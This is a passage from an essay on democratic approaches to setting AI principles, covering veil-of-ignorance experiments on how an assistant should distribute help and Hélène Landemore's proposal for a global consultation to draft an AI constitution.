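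The participants who didn't know their position were more likely to have the assistant help the worst off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and more often stuck to it after learning how it would affect them. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. This gives Rawls some support against Harsanyi, whose choosers would want the highest average. But the players stood to lose only some virtual wood and a little money, and someone who would share wood generously might reason differently about a 2% risk of death. The studies also did not let participants decide whether there should be an assistant, or commit DeepMind to using the principles they chose.

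Landemore proposes a much larger consultation. AI companies would first ask hundreds of millions of their users what they want the technology to do for them, "if anything", what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. Online discussions, citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums would then revise it. This comes closer than the company exercises to letting people refuse, because they could answer that they want AI to do nothing for them.

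If 30% of the world said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, a model looking for rules that most people could accept might leave their answer out of its summary. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. It found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and tended to understate the range of moral views around the world. Landemore would reduce this problem by reporting results by region and letting people correct the draft. No court could enforce the resulting constitution, but she hopes that governments would gradually come to respect it, as they have partly done with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

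She accepts that a consultation of AI users would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. People who had no say in a constitution for AI could likewise demand changes later, but only if humans still controlled whatever the companies had built in the meantime.
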